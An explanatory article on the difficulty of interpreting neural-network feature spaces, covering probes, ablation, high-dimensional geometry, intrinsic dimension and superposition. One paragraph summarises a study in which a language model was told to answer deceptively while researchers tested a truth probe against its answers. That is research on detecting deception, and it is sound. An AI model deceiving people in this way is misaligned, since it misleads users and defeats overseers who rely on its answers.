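# Why the feature spaces of deep neural networks are hard to interpret, and how joining layers adds to the difficulty

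## What a feature space is and how layers are joined

A deep neural network is a function made up of smaller functions called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and computes a new list, which the next layer takes as its input. The first list is the network's input, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and the last is its answer. Engineers choose the number of layers and the length of each list. Training then sets the weights, which are constants inside the layers, by adjusting them little by little until the network gives the right answers on example data. Nobody chooses what the lists between the input and the answer should mean. Anyone who has the model can read the numbers in these lists exactly, but it is still hard to tell what they represent, partly because of the geometry of very long lists and partly because of the way layers are joined.

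### A network small enough to work by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, three units in the middle (the "hidden" layer) and one output. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant and then applies ReLU, the rectified linear unit, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. With weights picked by hand:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
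h₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
output = 1·h₁ + 1·h₂ + 0·h₃

| Input | Sums before ReLU | After ReLU | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | (2, −2, 3) | (2, 0, 3) | 2 |
| (1, 2) | (−1, 1, 2) | (0, 1, 2) | 1 |

The third column shows activation vectors. An activation vector is the list of numbers a layer produces for one input. Read as coordinates, (2, 0, 3) and (0, 1, 2) are points in three-dimensional space, the first of them two steps along the first axis and three along the third. A layer's feature space is the space of all the activation vectors it can produce. It has one dimension for each number in the vector, and the number of dimensions is the layer's width, d, which is 3 here.

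The output is the distance between the two inputs. Without ReLU, h₁ and h₂ would cancel and the output would be 0 for every input. The third unit detects whether the two inputs add up to more than 1, but it has no effect on the output because its output weight is 0.

In this network every coordinate has a plain meaning, because a person chose the weights. In a trained network nobody has assigned meanings to the coordinates, and single units often respond to several unrelated things. A trained network also has many more coordinates. *Sheaves as a Framework for Understanding and Interpreting Model Fit* (Kvinge, Joslyn and colleagues, 2021) describes an image classifier as a large feature extractor, which turns the picture into a vector, followed by a much simpler prediction function, which turns the vector into an answer. Its example is ResNet-50, a widely used image network whose feature extractor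 takes a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers, and returns a vector of 2,048.

The extractor assigns each picture a position in the feature space. Kvinge and colleagues ran photographs of fruit through a ResNet-50 that had never trained on that collection, then reduced the 2,048 dimensions to two to view the result. Pictures of the same kind of fruit lay close together. Pictures with the stem facing the camera formed only small clumps in different regions, although a person could sort them at a glance. So a feature space can organize inputs clearly by one property and poorly by another, and we can't tell which from the number of dimensions alone.

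Language models are wider still. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a family of models from Meta. The version with 8 billion weights has 32 layers of width 4,096, and the version with 405 billion has 126 layers of width 16,384. These models compute a separate activation vector for every token (a word or piece of a word) at every layer. For a text of a thousand tokens, the smaller model therefore produces about 131 million numbers, not counting the longer vectors of 14,336 numbers that each layer computes internally.

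### Chaining, adding and concatenating

There are three basic ways to join a layer to what came before it:

- chaining: f₂(f₁(x))
- addition: x + f(x)
- concatenation: [x ; f(x)]

The hand-made network chains its layers. The output layer receives only (2, 0, 3), so it can use information about the original input (3, 1) only if those three numbers preserve it.

Addition requires f(x) to be as long as x. If x is (3, 1) and some layer computes (1, −2), the sum is (4, −1). The width stays at 2, but the input's part and the layer's part can't be identified from the sum alone. Concatenation places the lists side by side. Joining the input (3, 1) to its hidden activation (2, 0, 3) gives (3, 1, 2, 0, 3), which is longer but keeps the two sets of numbers separate. Addition and concatenation both create a skip connection, a link that carries a layer's output past later layers.

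Practically every deep network chains layers, and many combine chaining with addition or concatenation. In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, each layer adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write this sum at any depth as the vector for the input token plus everything the layers have added so far. DenseNet, a design for image networks, concatenates layer outputs instead of adding them. The language networks that Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) studied in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* also use concatenation, to compare two sentences. They make a vector for each sentence, u and v, and feed the next layer one long vector that holds u, v, their entry-by-entry product and their difference.

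The phrase "concatenating layers" is ambiguous. Strictly, it means placing layers' outputs side by side, but people often use it loosely for chaining, which means putting one layer after another. Chaining makes the numbers harder to interpret because it transforms the earlier list and may destroy part of it. Side-by-side placement keeps the earlier list whole, but it does not show which copy of a piece of information the later layers rely on.

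### Features, directions and probes

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is French". Barez and colleagues reserve the term for structures that also influence the network's behaviour, while Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, apply it to any concept that researchers try to measure or manipulate inside a network. The broader definition is more convenient because it leaves open whether a feature influences behaviour.

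The simplest way for a layer to represent a feature is to add a fixed vector to the activation whenever the feature is present, and more of that vector when the feature is stronger. That vector is the feature direction. If a layer with n features treats all of them this way, then

h(x) ≈ f₁(x)·w₁ + f₂(x)·w₂ + … + fₙ(x)·wₙ

where h(x) is the activation vector for input x, each w is a feature direction and each f(x) is that feature's value. This is the linear representation hypothesis. "Linear" describes the storage only. As *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) points out, the pattern in the input that a feature stands for is often highly nonlinear. No weighted sum of pixels detects a dog, but a layer that has detected one by other means may record the fact along a single direction.

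A decoder is any rule that recovers feature values from an activation vector. A linear decoder multiplies each entry of the vector by a weight and adds up the results, sometimes adding a constant. Researchers call a linear decoder a probe when they train it on labelled examples to recover a single named property.

A probe's weights also form a vector, but it generally differs from the feature's direction. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) illustrates the difference with two features, "cat" and "happy". To add numbers to that example, suppose "cat" has the direction (1, 0) and "happy" has the direction (1, 1). A text with "cat" at strength 2 and "happy" at strength 3 gives the activation (2, 0) + (3, 3) = (5, 3). Reading along the direction of "cat" gives 5 instead of 2, because "happy" adds 3 to the first coordinate. A probe with the weights (1, −1) gives 5 − 3 = 2, the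 correct strength, because those weights cancel any contribution from "happy".

The hypothesis is older than its name. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and others found that in the word vectors of a small language network, "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", as though there were one direction for gender. Lee and colleagues, who trace this history, report that such results varied between tests. One well-known set of word vectors scored 75% on an early test of such analogies and under 30% on a larger one. They separate a strong form of the hypothesis, in which every feature has a linear direction, from a weak form, in which some do. Researchers have already found features that contradict the strong form, such as days of the week arranged in a circle. No counterexample can refute the weak form, because it allows some features to have no linear direction. Lee and colleagues conclude that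 only a narrower claim, which specifies the model, the layer, the feature and the data, can be tested.

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) notes that there is no agreed formulation of what it means for a feature to be a direction. One reading requires only that each feature lie along a line. A stricter reading also requires that scaling the vector scale the feature. A network that stores the cosine of an angle along a line satisfies the first reading but not the second, because doubling the value gives a different cosine, possibly an impossible one, rather than a stronger version of the same feature. The equation above is therefore a working assumption, and the evidence for or against it comes from individual features in individual layers.

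### Four things "interpreting" can mean

Someone who has interpreted part of a feature space may have shown any of several things. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, grade claims about features on a scale of six levels. Four of them, in rising strength, cover most of the ground:

1. Presence: the activation carries information about the property, so that some decoder predicts it better than a guess made without the activation.
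2. Readability: a decoder of a stated kind recovers the property to a stated accuracy.
3. Identification: someone has found the direction along which the network itself stores the property.
4. Use: the network's decision depends on it, so that changing this part of the activation changes the output as predicted.

A definition of readability needs the words "of a stated kind" because a feature can be readable by one kind of decoder and not by another. Shi and colleagues give an example in which one number stores two yes-or-no features. The first feature adds 1 to the number when present, and the second subtracts 1. A decoder with a ReLU reads the first from positive values and the second from negative values, and fails only when both are present and cancel to 0. If each feature is independently present 5% of the time, this decoder accounts for about 95% of the variation in each. The best linear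 decoder accounts for half, however rare the features are, so a linear probe's poor result in this case does not show that the information is missing.

A probe's accuracy also depends on how the researcher defines the property. Lee and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Neel Nanda and others on a network trained on move records of the board game Othello. Linear probes were right 62 to 75% of the time when they classified the piece on a square as black or white, and 99% of the time when they classified it as "my piece" or "your piece".

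A very flexible decoder errs in the opposite direction, because it can learn the answers itself. Barez and colleagues describe a check that John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed in 2019. Researchers train the same decoder on the same inputs with random labels, then subtract its accuracy on those labels from its accuracy on the real property. If the difference is small, the decoder's accuracy comes more from its own learning than from what the network represents.

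Being able to read information from an activation does not show that the network uses it. Showing that requires an intervention. The simplest is ablation, which means removing or replacing part of an activation and checking whether the output changes. Removing everything along a direction w from an activation h gives h − (h·w / w·w)w, where the dot stands for multiplying matching entries and adding them up. In the hand-made network, let w = (0, 0, 1), the direction of the third unit. The activation (2, 0, 3) becomes (2, 0, 0) and the output is still 2. A trivial probe could read information about the sum of the inputs, and its direction was known exactly, but the network did not use it. Removing the first unit's direction instead gives (0, 0, 3), and the output drops to 0.

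Trained networks also show this difference between the information present in activations and the information the network uses. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count black shapes on a grid, which it learned to do without error. A vision transformer divides a picture into patches and keeps an activation vector for each, plus one extra vector from which it computes the answer. In the last layers, a linear probe on a patch containing a shape recovered the total count more than 90% of the time. But replacing that patch's activation with the same patch's activation from a picture with a different count did not change the prediction. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that by this depth the network no longer passes anything from the patches to the answer vector. In the middle layers, by contrast, probes on the patches recovered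 the count poorly, but swapping the patches' activations changed the answer. The study covers one network on artificial pictures, with swaps on 20 image pairs, so it shows that information can be present without being used, but not how often presence and use differ.

A feature space can contain information from the input that the network doesn't need for its task. Ravichander and colleagues trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences so that tense could not help. Probes could still distinguish past from present tense with 78 to 83% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, and they did about equally well on networks trained on mixed tenses. Much of the tense information came from the ready-made word vectors the networks started with. When the networks started with random word vectors instead, accuracy fell to between 60 and 63%.

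Ablation can also mislead, because an unchanged output may only mean that the network holds a second copy of the information elsewhere, as Barez and colleagues caution. Positive results are easier to interpret, and Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) report some in *Decodability is Not Causality*, from a language model with 9 billion weights. They instructed the model to answer true-or-false questions deceptively, and took a probe that reads truth from its activations. They split the probe's direction into candidate features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds each activation from a few entries of a large learned dictionary. Of the 100 candidates that counted most for the probe, only 12 were also among the 100 to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Removing sets of these shared candidates flipped between 13 and 27% of the answers, depending on the set's size.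 Removing sets of equal size that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random sets flipped 1%. When Tiwari and colleagues chose the candidates on one half of the questions and tested them on the other, the gap narrowed to 12% against 8.5%, so the ordering is better supported than the size of the difference.

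## Distances, angles and neighbours in thousands of dimensions

In thousands of dimensions, lengths, angles and neighbours behave very differently from how they do in three. This matters because a lot of interpretation relies on picturing a feature space as a three-dimensional space where similar inputs lie close together. For example, to find out what an activation vector represents, a researcher looks up its nearest neighbours and checks what those inputs have in common. The differences are easiest to see in random vectors, with every coordinate drawn independently from the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). Trained layers don't produce such vectors, but random vectors show the effect of the number of dimensions alone.

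### Random vectors are nearly perpendicular

The 8-billion-weight Llama model has width d = 4,096. The squared length of a random vector in that many dimensions is a sum of 4,096 squared coordinates, each with mean 1 and variance 2, so it has mean 4,096 and standard deviation √8,192, or about 90.5. The lengths themselves cluster at 64 with a spread of about 0.7. The spread stays near 0.7 at any large width while the typical length grows as √d, so the shell on which the points lie becomes thinner relative to its radius. The middle of the cloud is practically empty, even though each coordinate is most likely to be near 0. Small changes also add up. Altering every coordinate by 0.1 moves a point by 6.4, which partly explains why imperceptible changes to every pixel can mislead an image classifier.

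Angles cluster too, around 90 degrees. The dot product of two random vectors is a sum of 4,096 products with mean 0 and variance 1, so its standard deviation is 64. Dividing the dot product by the product of the two lengths, about 64 × 64, gives the cosine of the angle, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/64, or about 0.016. A cosine of 0 is a right angle, and 99.7% of pairs are between 87 and 93 degrees apart. In three dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1.

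No more than d directions can be exactly perpendicular to each other. Far more fit if each pair may deviate slightly, say by a cosine of up to e in either direction. For two random directions, the chance of a larger deviation is at most 2·exp(−de²/2). N directions form fewer than N²/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs that deviate too much is below

N² · exp(−de²/2)

This is at most 1 if N is at most exp(de²/4). An expected number below 1 means that some draws contain no bad pair, so a set of N nearly perpendicular directions exists.

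| Width d | Typical length | Spread of cosines | Directions for e = 0.1 | Directions for e = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 28 | 0.036 | 7 | 2,200 |
| 4,096 | 64 | 0.016 | 28,000 | 6 × 10¹⁷ |
| 16,384 | 128 | 0.008 | 6 × 10¹⁷ | 10⁷¹ |

The formula gives only a lower bound on the number of directions. At width 768 and e = 0.1, the bound is just 7, although the coordinate axes already supply 768 perpendicular directions. The bound does grow quickly, since doubling the width squares it. A layer can use these extra directions to store more features than it has dimensions.

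### Distances become almost equal

If lengths and angles hardly vary, distances can't vary much either. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (Lopez Fune, 2026) derives that for vectors with independent coordinates, the average distance grows as √d while the spread stays constant. The spread divided by the average therefore shrinks as 1/√d. For the random vectors above, distances cluster around 90.5 with a spread of 1. Among 500 such points, the farthest from a given point is about 6% farther than the nearest.

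Every point still has a nearest neighbour, but that neighbour is only slightly closer than the others, so a little noise can change which point is nearest. Lopez Fune tested this with sets of 500 points in up to 10,000 dimensions, and small disturbances changed the nearest neighbour more often as the dimension rose. The coordinates in these tests were independent. In a trained layer many coordinates vary together, so distances should concentrate less than the width alone suggests, but how much they concentrate has to be measured.

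### A few points become everyone's neighbour

Near-equal distances also produce hubs, a few points that are among the nearest neighbours of very many others, and many "antihubs", which are among the nearest neighbours of none. *GICDM* (Salvy, Talbot and Thirion, 2026) explains this with Pythagoras' theorem. Two random vectors x and y are nearly perpendicular, so the squared distance between them is close to |x|² + |y|². A slightly shorter vector therefore tends to be slightly closer to all the others. At d = 4,096, a vector of length 62 is about 89.1 from a typical vector, compared with 90.5 for a vector of length 64. The standard deviation of these distances is only about 0.7, so the shorter vector is closer by about two standard deviations. Deleting the hubs doesn't help, because the next most central points become hubs instead.

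Uneven density is the underlying cause of hubs. A point's neighbours tend to lie on its denser side, so points in the densest regions appear in the most neighbour lists. High dimension alone isn't enough to produce hubs. They disappeared when Salvy and colleagues spread 20,000 points evenly over a sphere in 32 dimensions, so that no point was more central than another. More data doesn't remove the problem, because the uneven density is a property of the distribution itself.

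Trained feature spaces contain hubs, points that appear in unusually many nearest-neighbour lists. Salvy and colleagues examined 17 combinations of an encoder (a network that turns inputs into vectors) and a dataset, and listed the five nearest neighbours of every point. Without hubs, the most frequent 1% of points would appear slightly more than twice as often as average, and fewer than 1% of points would appear in no list. For DINOv3, an image encoder with 4,096 dimensions, the top 1% appeared 8 to 10 times as often as average, and 20 to 26% of points appeared in no list. For DINOv2, which has 1,024 dimensions, 10 to 14% of points appeared in no list.

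One correction divides the distance between two points by the square root of μ₁μ₂, where μ₁ and μ₂ are each point's average distance to its own neighbours, and repeats this until all the averages agree. Across all 17 combinations, it lowered the average overrepresentation of the top 1% from 8.8 times to 1.7 and the average share of antihubs from 20% to almost none. Scaling all vectors to the same length lowered them only to 6.0 times and 12%. The correction evens out the counts by design, so these figures don't prove that the new neighbours are more alike in meaning. Salvy and colleagues cite earlier comparisons that suggest they are, since related corrections made nearest-neighbour classification more accurate.

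In *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025) looked for hubs in the comparison a language model itself makes, separately from those researchers make. They used five models with roughly 7 to 8 billion weights, and 50,000 fragments of 20 words from each of three text collections. To predict the next token, a model takes the dot product of its final activation with a vector for every token in its vocabulary and converts the results into probabilities. Nielsen and colleagues treat 1 minus the probability as a distance, so a fragment's ten nearest neighbours are its ten most likely next tokens. With v tokens in the vocabulary, the average distance is 1 − 1/v at any width. Distances can bunch around that average only if the model gives all tokens nearly equal probability, which no useful model does.

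Hubs still appeared. About 500 tokens were among the ten most likely for at least 100 fragments each, and every model had a token that was among the ten most likely for more than 10,000. But these hubs were common tokens such as "the", "and", commas and line breaks, and their popularity rose and fell with their frequency in the text being used. For Pythia, one of the five models, the correlation between a hub's popularity and its frequency was 0.71 when both came from the same collection and 0.25 when the frequencies came from a collection of books. These hubs are sensible guesses, since Pythia's top prediction was right 39% of the time when it was a hub, compared with 28% for other tokens.

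The comparisons that researchers make gave worse results. When Nielsen and colleagues measured straight-line distances between the final activations of different fragments, the hubs were fragments with no evident link to the texts around them. Distances between the models' vocabulary vectors produced hubs such as a line break followed by dozens of spaces, or a filler token named "madeupword0000". One Llama token was among the ten nearest neighbours of 75,630 others. Concentration can't be the whole explanation, because junk hubs appeared even in the three models (of five) whose vocabulary vectors had distances ranging down to zero. Nielsen and colleagues leave the cause open. A simple precaution when labelling an activation by its neighbours is to count how often each neighbour also appears in the neighbour lists of unrelated points.

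### A few oversized coordinates can decide the cosine

Random vectors have cosines near 0, but activations often don't. In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, Schulte and Rügamer (2026) compared the last-token activations of different prompts and found an average cosine of around 0.2 in a Llama and a Mistral model and around 0.8 in Pythia. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) reports an average cosine of 0.996 between two random sentences in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with 768 dimensions.

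A single coordinate can make unrelated vectors have a high cosine similarity. Suppose 767 coordinates are random with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the last one is 437 in every vector. The dot product of two vectors is then about 437² = 190,969, and each squared length is about 190,969 + 767. The cosine is 0.996 even though the vectors have nothing in common in the other coordinates. A smaller offset shared by every coordinate also raises the cosine. If every coordinate is a random count with mean 3 and variance 3, the cosine settles at 9/(9 + 3) = 0.75 however many coordinates there are. Subtracting the average vector from each vector removes this effect.

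Cosine similarity doesn't correct for a coordinate that varies much more than the others. In GPT-2, Parupudi found 41% of the total variance in a single coordinate. The study covered 19 text encoders and compared cosine with 18 other similarity measures, scoring each by its rank correlation with the labels in seven sets of sentence pairs. In the ten encoders where no coordinate held more than 1% of the variance, the best alternative beat cosine by a negligible 0.001. In the other nine, cosine averaged only 0.324, and a measure that compares the order of the coordinates instead of their sizes scored 0.053 higher. Ranking helps because a coordinate with an enormous value then counts only as the largest one.

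To test the cause, Parupudi removed the ten directions of greatest variance. In the nine uneven encoders, cosine's score rose to 0.417 and the advantage of the best alternative shrank by 87%. Removing ten random directions shrank it by only 10%. This is good evidence that the dominant directions lower cosine's score in these encoders, although removing them also removes any information they carry. In the ten even encoders, removing them lowered cosine's score slightly, so they held some useful information. A cosine of 0.9 between two activations therefore means little without knowing the cosine between unrelated inputs in the same layer.

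### Flat pictures must distort

Many papers show a feature space as a scatter plot, like the two-dimensional map of fruit photographs that Kvinge and colleagues made. In a plane, at most three points can all be equally far from each other, as the corners of an equilateral triangle are. The closest four points can come to this is a square, whose diagonals are 41% longer than its sides. In d dimensions, up to d + 1 points can be equally far apart. The d points one step along each axis, (1, 0, 0, …), (0, 1, 0, …) and so on, are all √2 apart, and another point √2 from each of them lies on the line through the origin that makes equal angles with all the axes.

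The distortion grows with the number of points. Suppose a flat plot shows N points, with the closest pair 1 unit apart and the farthest pair D units apart. Discs of radius ½ around the points don't overlap, and together they fit into a shape no more than D + 1 across. No such shape has a larger area than a circle of that diameter, so N can't exceed (D + 1)², and D is at least √N − 1. For the 4,097 equidistant points that fit in 4,096 dimensions, any flat plot, whatever method produced it, must show some pair at least 63 times as far apart as another.

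What readers can still learn from a plot depends on the method used to make it. A straight projection onto two directions never lengthens a distance, so points that are far apart in the plot are at least that far apart in the full space, but points that overlap in the plot may not be close at all. Methods such as UMAP, which arrange the points to keep neighbours together, do not guarantee this. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) used UMAP on the final activations of three language models and found tight clusters, with confident predictions inside them and uncertain ones along the edges. Mabrok computed the confidence from the full activations, so its agreement with the plot is some evidence for the clusters. The sizes of the clusters and the gaps between them are much less trustworthy, and any claim about them needs to be checked in the full space.

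### Estimating how many dimensions the data fill

Activations might occupy only a small part of their feature space. Each point on a curved sheet of paper in a room has three coordinates, but two numbers are enough to locate it on the sheet, so the sheet has an intrinsic dimension of two. If a layer of width 4,096 had an intrinsic dimension of 20, most of the problems above would look less serious, because distances would have far fewer independent ways to vary.

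The usual estimators work from neighbour distances. Suppose the data around a point fill m dimensions evenly, so that the number of points within distance r grows as rᵐ. Let T₁ and T₂ be the distances to the nearest and second-nearest neighbours. The nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius T₂, so the ratio T₂/T₁ exceeds a value s with probability s⁻ᵐ. The average of log(T₂/T₁) is then 1/m, which gives an estimator known as TwoNN:

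estimated m = 1 / average of log(T₂/T₁)

The estimated intrinsic dimension is 2 if the second neighbour is typically 65% farther away than the first, and about 20 if it is typically 5% farther. Other common estimators use more distant neighbours in the same way.

Across image and language networks, such estimates of dimension usually rise in the early layers and fall in the later ones. Mabrok found this pattern in six small language models with widths of 768 to 2,048. The estimates peaked near the middle of the network at about 20 to 22, or 1 to 3% of the width. Mabrok treats them as true dimensions and recommends narrower layers where they are low.

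When Schulte and Rügamer drew 5,000 points from balls of known dimension, TwoNN and a related estimator gave values that were too low, and the shortfall grew steeply with the true dimension. Researchers already knew of this bias and treated the estimates as lower bounds. They could still hope that the rise and fall across layers was real, because a consistent bias would not change the shape of the curve.

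### Why the true dimension cannot rise

Schulte and Rügamer prove that it isn't. Their proof relies on each layer being Lipschitz, which means there is a constant L such that the distance between two outputs is never more than L times the distance between the inputs. Weighted sums, ReLU, pooling, normalization and the addition of a skip connection are all Lipschitz, and so is any chain of Lipschitz functions.

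We can define the dimension of the data at a point as the exponent m for which the share of the data within a small distance r of the point shrinks like rᵐ. A Lipschitz layer sends everything within r of an input to within L·r of the corresponding output, so the output ball must hold at least as much of the data as the input ball did. If the output had a higher dimension M, its share would shrink like (L·r)ᴹ, which is less than rᵐ for small enough r. This contradiction means that the dimension can stay the same or fall but can't rise, so a layer can bend, stretch or fold a thread of data but can't turn it into a filled square.

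The conditions are mild. The attention step in transformers is Lipschitz only if its inputs are bounded, which they are for any finite collection of texts. Operations that jump, such as sending each token to one of several subnetworks, aren't Lipschitz, but cutting a set into finitely many pieces can't raise its dimension either. It also doesn't matter if the data form several separate surfaces. When Schulte and Rügamer estimated the dimension for single classes of photographs in an image network, the estimates still rose.

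A language model's vocabulary is finite, so the possible texts can be numbered one by one, and so can the activations they produce. Any such set has dimension zero, so in the strict sense this is the intrinsic dimension of every layer of every language model. An estimate of 20 therefore can't be a slightly wrong measurement of it.

The strict definition also limits what the theorem rules out, because the theorem concerns distances that shrink toward zero, while the estimators work at the distances between sampled points. An example is a strip 1 metre long and a tenth of a millimetre wide, with points about a centimetre apart. Any neighbour-based estimator would give it a dimension of about 1. A layer that stretches the width 10,000-fold turns the strip into a square, and the estimate rises to about 2. The strip already had two dimensions and the layer is Lipschitz, but the higher estimate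 reflects a real change of shape. Schulte and Rügamer are correct that the estimated patterns are "not at all indicative" of the true dimension, but the patterns may still describe the data at the scale of the sample.

### What the estimates do measure

Schulte and Rügamer used 10,000 prompts to look for the source of the rise in three language models of width 4,096. The width can't be the reason, because it is the same in every layer. In the early layers, the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts. If the two nearest neighbours are 5 and 6 away and both distances grow by 10, the ratio between them falls from 1.2 to 1.07 and the estimate rises from 5.5 to 15.5. Multiplying all the distances by the same factor would leave the ratio unchanged, so longer vectors can't explain the pattern unless their arrangement also changed.

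The best candidate is the way variance is spread over directions. Let pᵢ be the share of the total variance along the i-th principal direction. The entropy −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ is low when a few directions hold most of the variance and high when many share it. For two directions, it is 0.69 with equal shares and 0.06 with shares of 99% and 1%. Schulte and Rügamer found that this entropy rises and falls across layers much as the dimension estimates do, in both language models and image networks. No theorem rules out a rise in this entropy. However, their evidence is only that the curves are similar, and they didn't change the entropy to test whether the estimates would change too.

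Estimates of dimension also depend on which words are sampled. Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, estimated the dimension of activations at nouns and at prepositions in Qwen3-8B, a model from Alibaba. The estimate was higher for nouns in nearly every layer when the sample contained more than 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 prepositions. It was higher for prepositions when each group had 25 different words and 400 examples of each word, so the first result may not mean that nouns have a richer representation.

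Activations for the same word cluster together, so an estimator that uses only the k nearest neighbours stays inside one word's cluster if that word has more than k examples. With fewer examples, the neighbours include other words, and the estimator measures the arrangement of the vocabulary instead. In a sample of 10,000 activations with k = 128, this switch should begin at about 78 different words (10,000/128). Osman and colleagues confirmed the rule for k from 16 to 512 and saw the same pattern in seven other models.

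The earlier measurements therefore hold up better than their interpretation. The rise and fall across layers is a repeatable finding about neighbour distances, and a comparison between layers is fair if it uses the same inputs and the same estimator. Reported links with performance, such as lower estimates in the last hidden layer of image networks that generalize better, also remain valid as correlations. Comparisons between kinds of input need matched samples. The claim that activations lie on a surface of about 20 dimensions is no longer supported, and neither is the advice to build narrower layers. That advice would be doubtful even if the estimates were right, because a low intrinsic dimension doesn't mean that a few straight directions are enough to describe the activations. For example, a one-dimensional curve can wind through all 4,096 dimensions.

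## Why one neuron often responds to several unrelated things

The most direct way to interpret a layer is to examine its coordinates, called neurons, one at a time. Each neuron has a high value for some inputs and a low value for others. If the inputs that produce its highest values had something in common, that would be the neuron's meaning, but often they don't. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) reproduces a well-known example that Chris Olah and others published in 2017, a neuron in an image network that responds to two kinds of animal face and to car bodies. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

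A neuron can mix features for two reasons. The features may have directions that are perpendicular to each other but not aligned with the neuron axes, in which case rotating the coordinates undoes the mixing. Or the layer may hold more features than it has dimensions, so some directions have to overlap. Rotating the coordinates can't remove this overlap, because it leaves the angles between the directions unchanged.

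### Rotation mixes neurons but loses nothing

Suppose a layer of width 2 represents "French" along (1, 0) and "legal text" along (0, 1). A text with French at strength 2 and legal at strength 1 gives h = (2, 1), and each neuron has a single meaning. Now rotate the space by 45 degrees:

new neuron 1 = 0.707·French − 0.707·legal
new neuron 2 = 0.707·French + 0.707·legal

The activation becomes (0.71, 2.12), and both neurons respond to both features. The feature directions are now (0.707, 0.707) and (−0.707, 0.707). These are still perpendicular, so projecting the activation onto them gives back exactly 2 and 1.

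The next layer can compensate for the rotation. If the rotation matrix R turns h into Rh, and the next layer's weights change from A to ARᵀ, where Rᵀ is the reverse rotation, the next layer computes ARᵀRh = Ah, the same as before. So if a layer connects to the others only through weighted sums, any rotation can change its neurons without changing the network's outputs, and its space has no preferred axes. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) includes word vectors and the residual stream among such spaces. Training can still make one coordinate stand out, and Parupudi found 41% of GPT-2's variance in a single coordinate, but the design gives no reason to expect a coordinate to have a meaning.

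ReLU makes the choice of axes matter because it acts on each neuron separately. Applied to h = (2, −1), it gives (2, 0). Rotating h by 45° first gives (2.12, 0.71), which ReLU leaves unchanged, so rotating back returns (2, −1). ReLU can set a feature to zero without affecting the others if that feature has its own neuron, but it can only act on the sum of features that share a neuron. Elhage and colleagues expect this to encourage features to line up with neurons, but not to guarantee it.

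*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) supports the idea that the axes are special, contrary to the default view at the time that single neurons were no more interpretable than random mixtures of neurons. The researchers examined a layer of 256 neurons in AlexNet, an image network that they had trained to recognize places. Each neuron in this layer produces a map of values across the picture. The researchers marked the regions where a neuron's value was in its top 0.5% and compared them with regions that people had labelled with nearly 1,200 concepts. A neuron counted as a detector for a concept if the overlap between the two sets of regions was more than 4% of their combined area.

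Bau and colleagues then rotated the 256 coordinates at random and repeated the count. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, although the rotated layer supports exactly the same classifications. Smaller rotations caused smaller losses. A follow-up, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), found a large drop in two more AlexNets trained on different picture collections.

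The test shows that concepts line up with neurons more often than expected by chance. It doesn't show that each neuron has only one meaning, because each neuron received only its best-matching label. A neuron that responds to both faces and cars would count as one detector. The most common informal check, looking at the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly, is weaker still. Shi and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and others in which the top examples for random directions looked coherent about as often as those for trained neurons.

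### Superposition in a toy model

Superposition means storing features along overlapping directions from which a decoder can still recover them. This lets a layer store more features, n, than its width, d. A wide layer can hold a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions, but training does not necessarily use them.

Elhage and colleagues looked for superposition in a network small enough to inspect completely. Its input is a list f of n artificial features, each of which is 0 with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses this list into d numbers, h = Wf, and then tries to rebuild it. Each column of W is one feature's direction, and multiplying h by Wᵀ reads every feature along its own direction. Training minimizes the average of

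‖f − ReLU(WᵀWf + b)‖²

where b is a list of constants. In some of the experiments, errors on important features also counted more than errors on unimportant ones. With five features of varying importance and two dimensions, the solution depended on how rare the features were:

| How often each feature is absent | What the trained network stores |
|---|---|
| Never | The two most important features, at right angles |
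| 80% of inputs | The four most important, in two pairs of opposite directions |
| 90% of inputs | All five, arranged as a pentagon |

A version of the model without the ReLU stored only the d most important features, however rare the features were. The ReLU matters because features are never negative. When two features are stored in opposite directions and only one is active, reading the other gives a negative number, which the ReLU changes to 0, the correct value. Sharing a dimension this way causes an error only when both features are active, which becomes very unlikely as features become rarer.

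The pentagon also introduces errors into the readings. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so an active feature of strength 1 adds 0.31 to the reading of each neighbour, and ReLU doesn't remove positive numbers. Adding a negative constant b before the ReLU can remove this interference, but it also lowers the reading of the active feature. If all the directions are lengthened by a factor of 1.2 and b is −0.45, a feature of strength 1 reads as 1 and its neighbours read as 0, but a feature of strength 0.5 reads as 0.28. The network can store all five features this way, but with errors like this one.

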